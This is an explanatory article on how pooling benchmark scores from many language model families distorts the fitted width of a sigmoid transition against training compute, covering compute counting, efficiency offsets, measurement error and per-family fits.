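# Fitting one sigmoid to many language model families: how differences in compute efficiency change the measured width of a transition

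## Model families, training compute and the width of a sigmoid

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers usually build these models in families, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe. The recipe covers the training data, the architecture, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size) and the rule that sets how many tokens a model of a given size is trained on. Pythia, for example, has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

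Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. One much-cited benchmark, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has exam-like multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and random guessing earns 25%. When scores on a benchmark like this are plotted against training compute, they often stay near chance for small models, climb over some range, and then level off. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, describes the climb with a location and a width. The width is simple to calculate but can easily be misread, especially when the points come from many model families.

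### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training a model. Almost everyone estimates it with a formula from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting what happens to each parameter as the network processes one token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so that makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much, so that makes 4 more.

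GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports 3.14 × 10²³ because it uses a slightly more exact parameter count.

The 6ND formula leaves out some of the computation, mainly part of the attention operation, which relates tokens to each other. This hardly matters for large models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) reports a fuller count for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the results were 0.99 to 1.10 times the 6ND figure.

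For small models, the compute estimate depends heavily on whether embeddings (the parameters that translate tokens into vectors) are counted. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues leave them out of the parameter count N, while Hoffmann and colleagues include them. The largest Pythia model has about 12 billion parameters with embeddings and 11.3 billion without, but the smallest has 70 million with them and only 19 million without. The same eight models therefore span a factor of about 170 in compute if embeddings are counted and about 600 if they are not, and any curve fitted to their scores stretches accordingly. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports the same kind of effect for training loss (the model's average prediction error). It finds that counting embeddings makes the fitted improvement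 with compute look steeper, because they account for a larger share of the compute in small models. Two published widths are comparable only if both analyses counted parameters the same way. The figures below use total parameters, including embeddings.

Training compute C varies so much between models that a linear axis would crowd most of them near the left edge. Plots therefore use x = log₁₀ C, where one unit is an order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten in compute. GPT-3 is at x = 23.5, and doubling a model's compute always moves it 0.30 OOMs to the right.

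### From slope to width

The standard sigmoid is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − m)))

Here p is the score, m is the midpoint (the value of x at which p reaches one half) and β is the slope parameter, which sets how steeply the curve rises. Because the curve runs from 0 to 1, analysts first rescale scores to make chance 0 and the maximum 1. For example, GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU becomes (43.9 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 0.25.

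The curve approaches 0 and 1 without ever reaching them, so "the width of the rise" needs a cutoff, and the usual one is from 10% to 90% of the range. Rearranging the formula gives

β(x − m) = ln(p / (1 − p))

At p = 0.9 the right-hand side is ln 9, and at p = 0.1 it is −ln 9. The two points therefore lie at m + ln 9/β and m − ln 9/β, and the distance between them is

width = 2 ln 9 / β ≈ 4.39 / β OOMs

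The midpoint has dropped out. Moving a whole curve to the left or right leaves its width alone, and only β matters. A slope of β = 4.39 means that the rise takes one OOM, or ten times the compute. With β = 2 it takes 2.2 OOMs, a factor of about 160, and with β = 1 it takes 4.39 OOMs, a factor of almost 25,000. Modest-looking differences in a fitted slope are enormous differences in compute. (There is also a trap in the units. Some papers fit against the natural logarithm of compute, and then β has to be multiplied by ln 10 ≈ 2.30 before it goes into this formula.)

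### What differs between families

The table lists the largest model from each of five families that are often plotted together. Compute is calculated as 6ND for every model, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. These counts come from the developers' own papers, except for PaLM's, which come from the compilation in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022).

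| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter | Main data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 | Filtered Common Crawl, a scrape of the web (60%) |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 20 | Web pages (45%) and books (30%) |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 | Social media conversations and web pages |
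| LLaMA (Meta) | 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 21 | Common Crawl (67%) |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 2023 | 12 billion | 300 billion | 2.2 × 10²² | 25 | The Pile, a curated English collection |

The tokens-per-parameter column has a history behind it. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models and rather little on more text, and GPT-3's generation followed that advice. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by building Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU where Gopher had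 scored 60.0%. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the optimiser, the tokenizer and the proportions of the data mix changed slightly too.)

Later developers went well past 20 tokens per parameter. The rule is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss out of a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, and a company that will serve a model to millions of people also cares about running costs. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason for training small models for longer, and reports that its 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens. Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, 2024). On a plot against training compute, such a model sits further right than an equally able model whose developer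 minimized only training cost.

The ratio of training tokens to parameters can also vary within a family. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained every model size on the same 300 billion tokens, so the smallest model got about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the largest got 25. The GPT-3 family also used a fixed number of tokens, and its ratios range from 2,400 down to 1.7. "One recipe" here means a fixed amount of text, and a family with a constant ratio could trace a somewhat different curve.

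Model families differ in the quality and mixture of their training data. Brown and colleagues oversampled the sources they considered better, so GPT-3 saw its Wikipedia text 3.4 times but less than half of its Common Crawl text. LLaMA uses only public data, including 177 GB of books and academic papers, whereas Chinchilla's book collection is about 2 TB. Touvron and colleagues suggest this is one reason LLaMA trails Chinchilla and PaLM on MMLU, though they didn't test it. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) provides better-controlled evidence. It compared models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on different datasets, and diverse, high-quality text gave better results on tasks given without worked examples.

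*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collects scores for 77 models, which show how large the effect can be. Pythia 12B, trained with 2.16 × 10²² FLOP, scores 25.6% on MMLU, which is about chance. Microsoft's Phi-2, trained with 2.27 × 10²² FLOP, scores 57.9%. Phi-2 learned partly from synthetic text, and some of its lead may come from text that resembles exam questions. Even so, this 32-point gap at nearly the same compute is larger than the gap between GPT-3 and Chinchilla. Not every change to the data has such an effect. Biderman and colleagues trained each Pythia size a second time on a deduplicated copy of the Pile and saw no clear benefit.

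Architecture and hyperparameters probably matter less among these models, which are all transformers. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 at a fixed parameter count, and the loss changed by only a few percent. LLaMA differs from GPT-3 in its activation function and in how it encodes word positions. Pythia computes attention and feed-forward layers in parallel, yet its scores are close to those of OPT, Meta's imitation of GPT-3, at equal size. The optimiser can make a visible difference, though. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 680-million-parameter model with Gopher's settings and again with Chinchilla's, which use a newer optimiser and keep a higher-precision copy of the weights. The model trained with Chinchilla's settings performed clearly better.

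### One recipe scaled up, or a field that changed recipes

All of these differences affect a family's compute efficiency, meaning how little training compute it needs to reach a given score, relative to a reference family. Wei and colleagues plot several families on one compute axis. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models begin to score above the floor at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, while LaMDA, a Google family, needs about 10²³, roughly five times as much. Wei and colleagues caution that the scale at which an ability appears isn't a fixed property of the ability, and that better data may lower it. Ruan and colleagues allow for such differences in their equations by giving each family its own slope and intercept, and therefore its own midpoint.

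People use a transition width to learn how much more compute separates weak from strong performance, but that question can be read in two ways.

A developer whose model scores near the bottom of the range, and who plans to build a bigger version with the same recipe, needs the width for that recipe. This is 4.39/β, with β taken from the recipe's own curve. An analyst looking back over several years may instead want to know how much training budgets grew across the industry while scores went from poor to excellent. That is the width for a changing field. Developers were changing their data, token counts and optimisers during those years, so the midpoint m moved while x increased. This width is reasonable to measure, but it depends on which recipes happened to be used at which budgets, so it may not apply to the next decade or to a single company's next model.

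A rough calculation with MMLU shows how much the width measured within one model family can differ from the width measured across families. In Ruan and colleagues' data, the smallest LLaMA model scores 35.7% and the largest 63.9%, with 1.13 OOMs of compute between them. After rescaling, the sigmoid through those two points has β ≈ 1.65 and a width of about 2.7 OOMs. GPT-3 and Chinchilla score 43.9% and 67.6% but are only 0.27 OOMs apart, and the sigmoid through them has β ≈ 5.0 and a width of about 0.9 OOMs. Neither estimate deserves much trust, because two points determine a two-parameter curve exactly and leave no data to check the fit. If the GPT-3–Chinchilla curve described a single training recipe, 7.5 times more compute would take a model from 10% of the range to 90%. On the LLaMA curve, the factor is about 460. We shouldn't expect GPT-3's recipe to go from 10% to 90% with 7.5 times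 more compute, because most of what separates it from Chinchilla is a twelvefold change in tokens per parameter, along with different data and a newer optimiser.

Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with the same compute budget but scored differently, so the curve through them is a vertical line with a width of zero. BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, used about five times as much compute as LLaMA 13B but scores 31% on MMLU against LLaMA's 48%, so a curve through that pair slopes downward. A fit to dozens of models averages over many such pairs, and the fitted transition can be wider or narrower than that of any single recipe, depending on how efficiency varies with compute across the models.

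## What pooling does to the fitted width, in theory

The easiest case to work out is one where every family follows a sigmoid with the same slope β and only the position of the curve differs. For a model from a given family, the score is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x + δ − m)))

where m is now the midpoint of a reference family, and δ is the efficiency offset, in OOMs, of the model's own family. A positive δ means that the family's curve lies to the left of the reference curve. With δ = 0.5, for example, the family reaches any given score with 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times less compute than the reference family needs.

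The sum x + δ is the logarithm of effective compute. All the models would fall on a single curve with slope β if they were plotted against x + δ, using the right δ for each family. A pooled fit on raw compute leaves out δ, and the effect on the fitted width depends on how δ varies with x.

### Offsets that have nothing to do with compute

Suppose efficient and inefficient families are equally common at every compute budget. At any x, some models score above the reference curve and others below it, and a sigmoid fitted to all the scores runs roughly through their average. This average is flatter than the curve of any single family, because a few efficient families raise it near the bottom of the rise and a few inefficient ones lower it near the top.

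Biostatisticians know the effect from clinical trials, where each patient has a "subject-specific" curve and the average over patients is the "population-averaged" curve. The textbook chapter *Dichotomous or binary responses* plots a made-up example in which the individual curves differ only in position, and their average is visibly flatter than any of them. This happens because averaging the outputs of a curved function gives a different result from applying the function to the average input. For example, two models with logits of 1 and 2 (the logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p))) score 73.1% and 88.1%, an average of 80.6%, but a model with the average logit, 1.5, scores 81.8%.

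The usual approximation for the size of the effect appears in *Analyzing Incomplete Discrete Longitudinal Clinical Trial Data*. If the individual curves are logistic, and normally distributed shifts with standard deviation σ on the logit scale separate them, then the individual slope is √(1 + c²σ²) times the averaged slope, with c = 16√3/(15π) ≈ 0.588. An offset of s OOMs moves the logit by βs, and c² is about 0.346, so for model families

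pooled slope ≈ β / √(1 + 0.346 β²s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the efficiency offsets. The odd-looking constant comes from swapping the logistic curve for a normal one. With this c, the normal cumulative curve Φ(cz) lies almost on top of the logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Now Φ(c(a + u)) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z falls below c(a + u), which is the same as the probability that Z − cu falls below ca. If the shift u is itself normal with variance σ², then Z − cu is normal with variance 1 + c²σ². Averaging over u therefore gives Φ(ca/√(1 + c²σ²)), the same kind of curve with its slope divided by the square root.

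If each family has a width of 1.5 OOMs, so that β = 4.39/1.5 ≈ 2.93, and the offsets have s = 0.5, then β²s² ≈ 2.15. The square-root factor is 1.32, and the pooled width is 1.5 × 1.32 ≈ 2.0 OOMs. Averaging the curves numerically also gives 2.0, so the approximation is good enough here. A developer inside one of these families needs about 32 times as much compute to go from 10% to 90%, while the pooled curve implies about 95 times as much.

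The formula is easier to remember in terms of widths. If W is the width within a family, then

pooled width ≈ √(W² + (2.58 s)²)

The squared width of the pooled curve is the sum of two squared widths, one from the transition within each family and one from the differences between families. If each family jumped from 0 to 1 in a single step, only the second would remain. The pooled curve would then show the fraction of families that had already jumped, and if the jump points were normally distributed, it would take 2.56 standard deviations to rise from 10% to 90%.

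| Width within each family (OOMs) | Pooled width, s = 0.25 | Pooled width, s = 0.5 | Pooled width, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Pooling widens sharp transitions the most. Offsets with s = 0.5 OOMs almost triple a width of 0.5 but add only a tenth to a width of 3. Estimating the within-family width from the pooled width is risky for the same reason. A pooled width of 2.0 implies a within-family width of 1.5 if s is 0.5, but only 0.85 if s is 0.7, and few analysts know s that precisely.

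The effect can be large in real data. In the textbook chapter's example, which uses data from patients with a toenail infection over months of treatment, the estimated variance between patients is 16.1 on the logit scale. By the formula, an individual patient's curve is about 2.6 times as steep as the average curve.

All of this widening comes from averaging scores. Converting each score to a logit before fitting a straight line avoids it, because the offset then only adds scatter around a line with the right slope. But a score at or below chance has no logit after rescaling, so the analyst has to drop such models or raise their scores, and each choice can distort the slope differently.

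### Offsets that rise or fall with compute

The flattening formula holds only if the offsets are independent of compute. *Deviations from the population-averaged versus cluster-specific relationship for clustered binary data* presents datasets that break this condition, where the expected flattening doesn't necessarily appear. The condition looks doubtful for language models, since the developers with the largest budgets may well have better or worse training recipes than the rest.

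Let efficiency grow by κ OOMs for every OOM of compute, so that δ = κ(x − x₀), where x₀ is the compute at which the offset is zero. Substituting this into the sigmoid turns βx into β(1 + κ)x. The slope rises by a factor of 1 + κ, and the width becomes

pooled width = W / (1 + κ)

For example, three hypothetical developers, A, B and C, each release one model, and each developer's recipe has a width of 3 OOMs. The table gives the models' scores when all three are equally efficient, when efficiency rises with compute, and when it falls with compute.

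| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Score, κ = 0 | Score, κ = 0.5 | Score, κ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²¹ | 19% | 10% | 32% |
| B | 10²² | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 10²³ | 81% | 90% | 68% |
| Width of the curve through the scores | | 3.0 OOMs | 2.0 OOMs | 6.0 OOMs |

With κ = 0.5, developer A is half an OOM less efficient than B, and C is half an OOM more efficient. The curve rises from 10% to 90% between A and C, so the rise appears to take 100 times more compute. With A's own recipe, it still takes 1,000 times more, so A would reach only about 68% if it scaled up by a factor of 100.

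The simplest reason to expect a positive κ is that compute budgets and efficiency both grow over time. If both grow steadily, κ is the yearly growth of efficiency divided by the yearly growth of compute, both in OOMs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or 0.61 OOMs. If efficiency doubled every year (0.30 OOMs), κ would be about 0.5, as in the table. Later estimates of efficiency growth can replace this doubling without changing the argument.

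The GPT-3–Chinchilla pair is an extreme case. The sigmoid through their MMLU scores has β ≈ 5.0, compared with 1.65 for the one through two LLaMA models. If every recipe had a slope of 1.65, then 1 + κ would have to be about 3. Chinchilla would have gained about 0.55 OOMs from its better recipe, about twice the 0.27 OOMs it gained from extra compute.

A negative κ has several less obvious causes. A developer with a small budget has a strong reason to improve its data, and Phi-2's lead over Pythia 12B suggests how much this can help. At the high-compute end, developers who train far beyond 20 tokens per parameter to save running costs use more training compute than they need to reach their scores. In the table's last column, A is half an OOM more efficient than B, and C is half an OOM less efficient, which doubles the measured width to 6 OOMs. At κ = −1, the efficiency losses would cancel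 the extra compute and the curve would be flat.

Scatter and trend can also occur together. If offsets follow the trend κ with a leftover scatter of s OOMs around it, the pooled width is roughly √(W² + (2.58 s)²)/(1 + κ). In the earlier example, with W = 1.5 and s = 0.5, scatter widens the curve by a factor of 1.32, and a κ of 0.32 would shrink it back to 1.5. The pooled width would then be correct only because the two effects cancel, which would not be visible in a smooth-looking plot.

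If each family supplies a single model, the scores determine only the product β(1 + κ). A pooled width of 2.0 OOMs is equally consistent with recipes that have a width of 3.0 and κ = 0.5 and with recipes that have a width of 1.5 and κ = −0.25. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges a closely related difficulty in using published models to estimate how fast efficiency has risen. Developers introduced better algorithms and larger scale at the same time, which makes the two contributions hard to separate.

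Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that adjusting for release year does not remove the problem, because developers see how good their algorithms are, for instance in small experiments, before choosing their budgets. Whitfill analyses a regression of log loss on log dataset size and year. In large samples, the fitted slope equals the true slope times the same factor, 1 + κ, where κ is now the slope of unmeasured algorithmic quality on log dataset size after removing the time trend.

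Whitfill leaves the sign of κ open. It would be positive if the firms with the largest datasets also have the best engineers, but negative if firms that already lead thanks to better algorithms have less need to scale up. One comparison suggests it is negative. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed find an exponent on dataset size of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues get about 0.04 from published models. Taken at face value, the slope from published models is nine times too shallow, which implies κ ≈ −0.9. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. The comparison is also based on loss, and a benchmark sigmoid may not have the same bias.

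A simulation in the same note shows how far such selection could bias the estimate. Whitfill kept the real dataset sizes and years from Ho and colleagues' data, and generated losses with a true rate of algorithmic progress of 45% a year. When hidden quality had a correlation of 0.5 with log dataset size, the regression overestimated the effect of scale and estimated progress at only 16.5% a year. With a correlation of −0.5, it estimated 93%. The exact figures depend on how much hidden quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

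Even if efficiency and compute were unrelated in the long run, they would usually be correlated by chance in a small sample. For example, eight families might have one model each, with standard deviations of 1 OOM in log compute and 0.5 OOM in offset. Chance alone would then give κ a standard deviation of about 0.5/√8 ≈ 0.18. In about a third of such samples, this would narrow or widen the curve by a factor of roughly 1.2 or more, on top of the flattening from scatter.

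### Slopes within families and between them

Most datasets contain several sizes from each family, so the factor 1 + κ applies to only part of the data. On the logit scale it is possible to say exactly which part. Let y be a model's logit, and write each model's x and y as the family's mean plus the model's distance from that mean. The least-squares slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Both split cleanly into a part within families and a part between them, because distances from a family's mean sum to zero within the family and the cross terms vanish. This gives

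pooled slope = (V_W × β_W + V_B × β_B) / (V_W + V_B)

V_W is the variance of log compute within families, and V_B is the variance of the family means, weighting each family by its number of models. β_W is the slope within families, and β_B is the slope of the line through the family means. The pooled slope is the average of β_W and β_B, weighted by V_W's and V_B's shares of the total variance in log compute.

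If the offsets have a linear trend with slope κ across the family means, then β_B = β_W(1 + κ), and the pooled slope simplifies to β_W(1 + λκ), where λ is the between-family share of the variance.

Now suppose developers A, B and C each use the same recipe to add one model with a tenth of the compute and another with ten times the compute. The family means in log10 compute are 21, 22 and 23, and each family has models at −1, 0 and 1 relative to its mean. The variance between families equals the variance within them, so λ = 0.5. With κ = 0.5, the pooled width is now 3/1.25 = 2.4 OOMs instead of 2.0, and with κ = −0.5 it is 3/0.75 = 4.0 instead of 6.0. Adding the smaller and larger models brings both widths closer to the true width of 3. A dataset of only flagship models has λ = 1, so the error is not reduced in this way.

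These weights are exact for an unweighted regression on logits. In a sigmoid fitted to raw scores, however, models near the floor or ceiling have little influence on the slope. Pythia's eight sizes span 2.2 OOMs, which would contribute a lot to V_W, but even the largest is near chance on MMLU. These models therefore provide almost no information about how steeply a Pythia-style recipe's scores would rise once they exceeded chance.

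Psychologists have the same problem with repeated measurements of many people. *To center or not to center?* (Hamaker and Grasman, 2015) illustrates it with typing. A person makes more typos when typing faster, but people who type faster on average make fewer because they are more practised. A regression that doesn't separate these two effects returns what Hamaker and Grasman, quoting a standard textbook, call "an uninterpretable blend" of the within-person and between-person slopes.

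Hamaker and Grasman also simulated this with 100 people measured 20 times each, using a slope of 0.3 within each person and a slope of 1 between people's averages. The predictor varied equally within and between people, so by the formula above a plain pooled regression would give about 0.65. They tried a common compromise, a random-intercept model, which gives each person a separate baseline but assumes that the baselines are unrelated to the predictor. Its estimated slope was between 0.32 and 0.49, depending on the noise. Subtracting each person's average from the predictor gave 0.30, the true within-person slope.

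The same remedy works for language models. Subtracting each family's mean log compute removes V_B and any trend in efficiency between families. On logits, this is equivalent to fitting a shared slope with a free midpoint for each family. Treating the midpoints as draws from a common distribution is not equivalent, although both methods are called controlling for family. In the simulation, the slope estimated that way still included some of the between-group slope.

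### Errors in the compute figures

So far x has been the true log compute. For many models x is an estimate, and an error in x moves a point horizontally, just as an offset does.

The effect depends on how the error arises. In classical error, the recorded value scatters around the true one, as with an imprecise meter, whereas in Berkson error the true value scatters around the recorded one. *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression* (Oraby, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) studies a typical source of Berkson error. Epidemiologists often don't know how strong a magnetic field each worker was exposed to, so they assign everyone the average for their occupation, and individual exposures vary around that average. Assigning a typical hardware utilisation to every model whose utilisation is unknown creates the same kind of error.

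A Berkson error is mathematically the same as an offset unrelated to compute. It leaves a straight-line fit to the logits unbiased but flattens a sigmoid fitted to scores. The widening formula applies, with the standard deviation of the error in place of s. This is consistent with the general rule in Oraby and colleagues that Berkson error doesn't bias linear regression but can bias nonlinear models.

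A classical error flattens even a straight line, as *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* explains for radiation doses. The models with the highest recorded compute include a disproportionate number whose figures are too high, and the opposite happens at the low end, so the points spread out horizontally while their scores stay put. The slope shrinks by the attenuation factor

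(variance of true log compute) / (variance of true log compute + variance of the error)

For logistic regression this holds only approximately, and only when the effect is small to moderate, the measurement error is small, or both, according to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*. A narrow transition is a large effect, so the factor is least reliable for the steepest curves.

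Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a public database of AI models, gives an idea of how large the errors are. Each entry in the database has a grade for how far the true figure might plausibly be from the recorded one, and each grade has a 90% interval. If the errors are normal, their standard deviation is the interval's half-width divided by 1.645. The table shows how each grade would affect a true width of 1.5 OOMs if every model had that grade. The last column assumes that true log compute has a standard deviation of 1 OOM.

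| Grade | 90% interval | Standard deviation of error (OOMs) | Width with Berkson error, fit to scores | Width with classical error, fit to logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 either way | 0.30 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 either way | 0.61 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 either way | 0.91 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

For open models with published parameter and token counts, the real error is probably well inside the "Confident" interval, and the widening is negligible. Compute estimates for closed models are less certain. Epoch AI gives its GPT-4 estimate the lowest confidence grade because the estimate relies on secondhand reports of training time. Closed models also tend to be at the far right of the plot, where one point can change the slope a lot. Epoch AI infers some compute figures from benchmark scores and advises leaving those out of any analysis that relates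 scores to compute, because noise in the scores would carry over into the compute figures.

Some compute errors are shared by a whole family. If a developer misstates a family's training token counts by the same factor, all of its models shift by the same distance along the log-compute axis. No statistical method could distinguish this shift from a real efficiency offset. The shift leaves slopes within the family correct, so it doesn't affect the width from a per-family fit, but independent errors in each model's compute distort that width badly.

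### What a per-family width costs in precision

Fitting each family separately removes every bias that comes from a constant offset, but it leaves few models for each fit. Ruan and colleagues note that open families usually come in only three to five sizes, too few for reliable predictions about scaling, and some of those sizes may be at chance or near the ceiling on a given benchmark.

Suppose a family has two informative models, one OOM apart, which score 30% and 70% of the range on a 250-question test. Their logits are −0.85 and 0.85, so the slope β is about 1.69 per OOM and the width is 4.39/1.69 ≈ 2.6 OOMs. Two kinds of noise affect this estimate.

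- **Sampling of questions.** A test with n questions measures a logit with a standard error of 1/√(np(1 − p)). For n = 250 and p = 0.3 or 0.7, this is 0.14.
- **Scatter of models around their family's curve.** Training runs differ in luck, and prompt formats suit some models better than others. Assume a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, which is a guess for the purpose of illustration.

The two errors combine to √(0.14² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.33 logits per model, or 0.33 × √2 ≈ 0.47 logits for the difference between two models. That is 28% of the measured difference of 1.69 logits, so the width is about 2.6 ± 0.7 OOMs. On a four-choice test, lucky guesses add noise and raise the error in the width slightly, to just under 0.8 OOMs.

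The "± 0.7" makes the uncertainty look more symmetrical than it is, because the noise acts on β and the width is proportional to 1/β. Two standard errors either side of the slope correspond to widths of 1.7 and 5.8 OOMs, or about 50 and 600,000 times more compute. For the same reason, overestimates of the width are larger than underestimates, so averaging the widths of many small families would give about 2.8 OOMs or higher even if the true width were 2.6 everywhere. Averaging the slopes and converting the result into a width avoids most of this bias.

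Even an infinitely long test would only reduce the error to ± 0.65, because most of the error comes from the assumed scatter between models. A third model halfway between the other two wouldn't improve the estimate of the slope, but it would give some indication of whether the curve has the right shape. Greater distance between the two models would help more. If they were 2 OOMs apart, at about 16% and 84% of the range, the error would fall to about ± 0.4. If the compute figures had independent errors at Epoch AI's "Confident" level, the distance between the models would be uncertain by 0.4 OOMs, and the total error on the original width would be about ± 1.3.

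So a biased pooled width can easily be closer to the truth than an unbiased per-family one. With W = 2.6 and offsets that are unrelated to compute and have a standard deviation of 0.5 OOMs, pooling gives 2.9. That bias of 0.3 is less than half the standard error of the two-model estimate, which is about 0.7. Ignoring the pooled fit's sampling error, its bias would reach 0.7 only if the offsets had a standard deviation of about 0.8 OOMs, a factor of six in compute. The case for separate fits is much stronger when efficiency trends with compute. If κ = −0.3 and there is one model per family, the pooled width is 3.7, and adding more families shrinks the standard error without removing the bias.

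### Families that a sideways shift can't line up

The analysis above assumed that one number per family, δ, describes how its curve differs from the others, which is false if the slopes differ. Suppose two families have the same midpoint but widths of 1.5 and 3 OOMs. The family with the wider curve reaches 10% with 0.75 OOMs less compute than the other (a factor of 5.6), but needs 0.75 OOMs more to reach 90%. Which family is more efficient therefore depends on the score, and no horizontal shift makes the curves coincide. The average of the two curves is about 2.2 OOMs wide, which is not the width of either family's curve.

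Gundlach and colleagues measured an efficiency gap that changes with scale. They trained small transformers and LSTMs (an older network that reads text one token at a time) with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. After allowing for the part of the loss that no model can remove, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. In terms of δ, the transformer's advantage grew from 0.9 to 1.5 OOMs.

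That result may matter less for today's plots, since nearly every model on them is a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also compared a modern transformer with one in which they had reversed four later improvements. The two scaled at almost the same rate, so a constant shift would describe the difference well. A constant shift is less accurate when the ratio of tokens to parameters changes. They calculated that the gain from switching from Kaplan and colleagues' advice to Hoffmann and colleagues' grows with scale, although it stays below a factor of ten over much of the range in current use. This calculation assumes that developers followed the published rules. If they did, a single offset only roughly captures the difference between GPT-3's generation and Chinchilla's. These results are all for loss, and a benchmark could magnify or hide the difference.

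Varying slopes also complicate the widening formula. *A Transformation Perspective on Marginal and Conditional Models* (2019) derives the flattening for a closely related model. When only the position of the curves varies, the averaged curve is flatter by a constant factor. When slopes vary too, the factor changes along the axis, so a single value of s would not correct the pooled width everywhere.

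Statisticians can let slopes vary if they have enough models. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual benchmark results, gives every family its own baseline and its own slope on the logarithm of parameter count, because each family may improve at its own rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) keeps the slope on compute fixed while efficiency improves. It acknowledges that progress might be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but has too little data to test this in detail.

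Ceilings cause a problem that is harder to correct. Suppose a family's scores level off at 80% of the range because its training data contains almost nothing in some of the languages a benchmark covers, but the family otherwise matches a reference family with a width of 1.5 OOMs. It needs 0.4 OOMs more compute than the reference family to reach 70%, and 1 OOM more to reach 79%. No value of δ can express the difference at 90%, which the reference family reaches, because no amount of compute would get the other family to that score.

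## Pooled fits on raw training compute

Much of the interest in sharp transitions comes from the 2022 plots in which Wei and colleagues showed GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM on shared compute axes. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They drew a separate line for each family and fitted no sigmoid, so any pooling is done by the reader. On many panels, scores stay near chance up to 10²² FLOP or beyond and then rise sharply.

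On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla stay near chance even at their largest sizes, while PaLM 540B, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scores clearly above chance. The apparent threshold lies in the 0.63 orders of magnitude of compute between Chinchilla and PaLM. These two models also differ in their data and in tokens per parameter.

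Wei and colleagues supply a good reason not to treat such thresholds as facts about compute. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B score near chance but PaLM 62B scores above it, with fewer parameters and less training compute. If PaLM 62B saw about as many tokens as PaLM 540B, the 6ND formula gives it 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³. Without PaLM 62B on the plot, the whole rise on these tasks would seem to need the 0.9 OOMs between GPT-3 and PaLM 540B. With it, at least part of the rise takes no extra compute at all. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and architectural differences as possible causes, but nobody had tested each difference separately, since that would have cost too much. (They picked out these 14 tasks because PaLM 62B does well on them, so they don't show how large PaLM's advantage is on a typical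 task.)

### Why a handful of points can look like a jump

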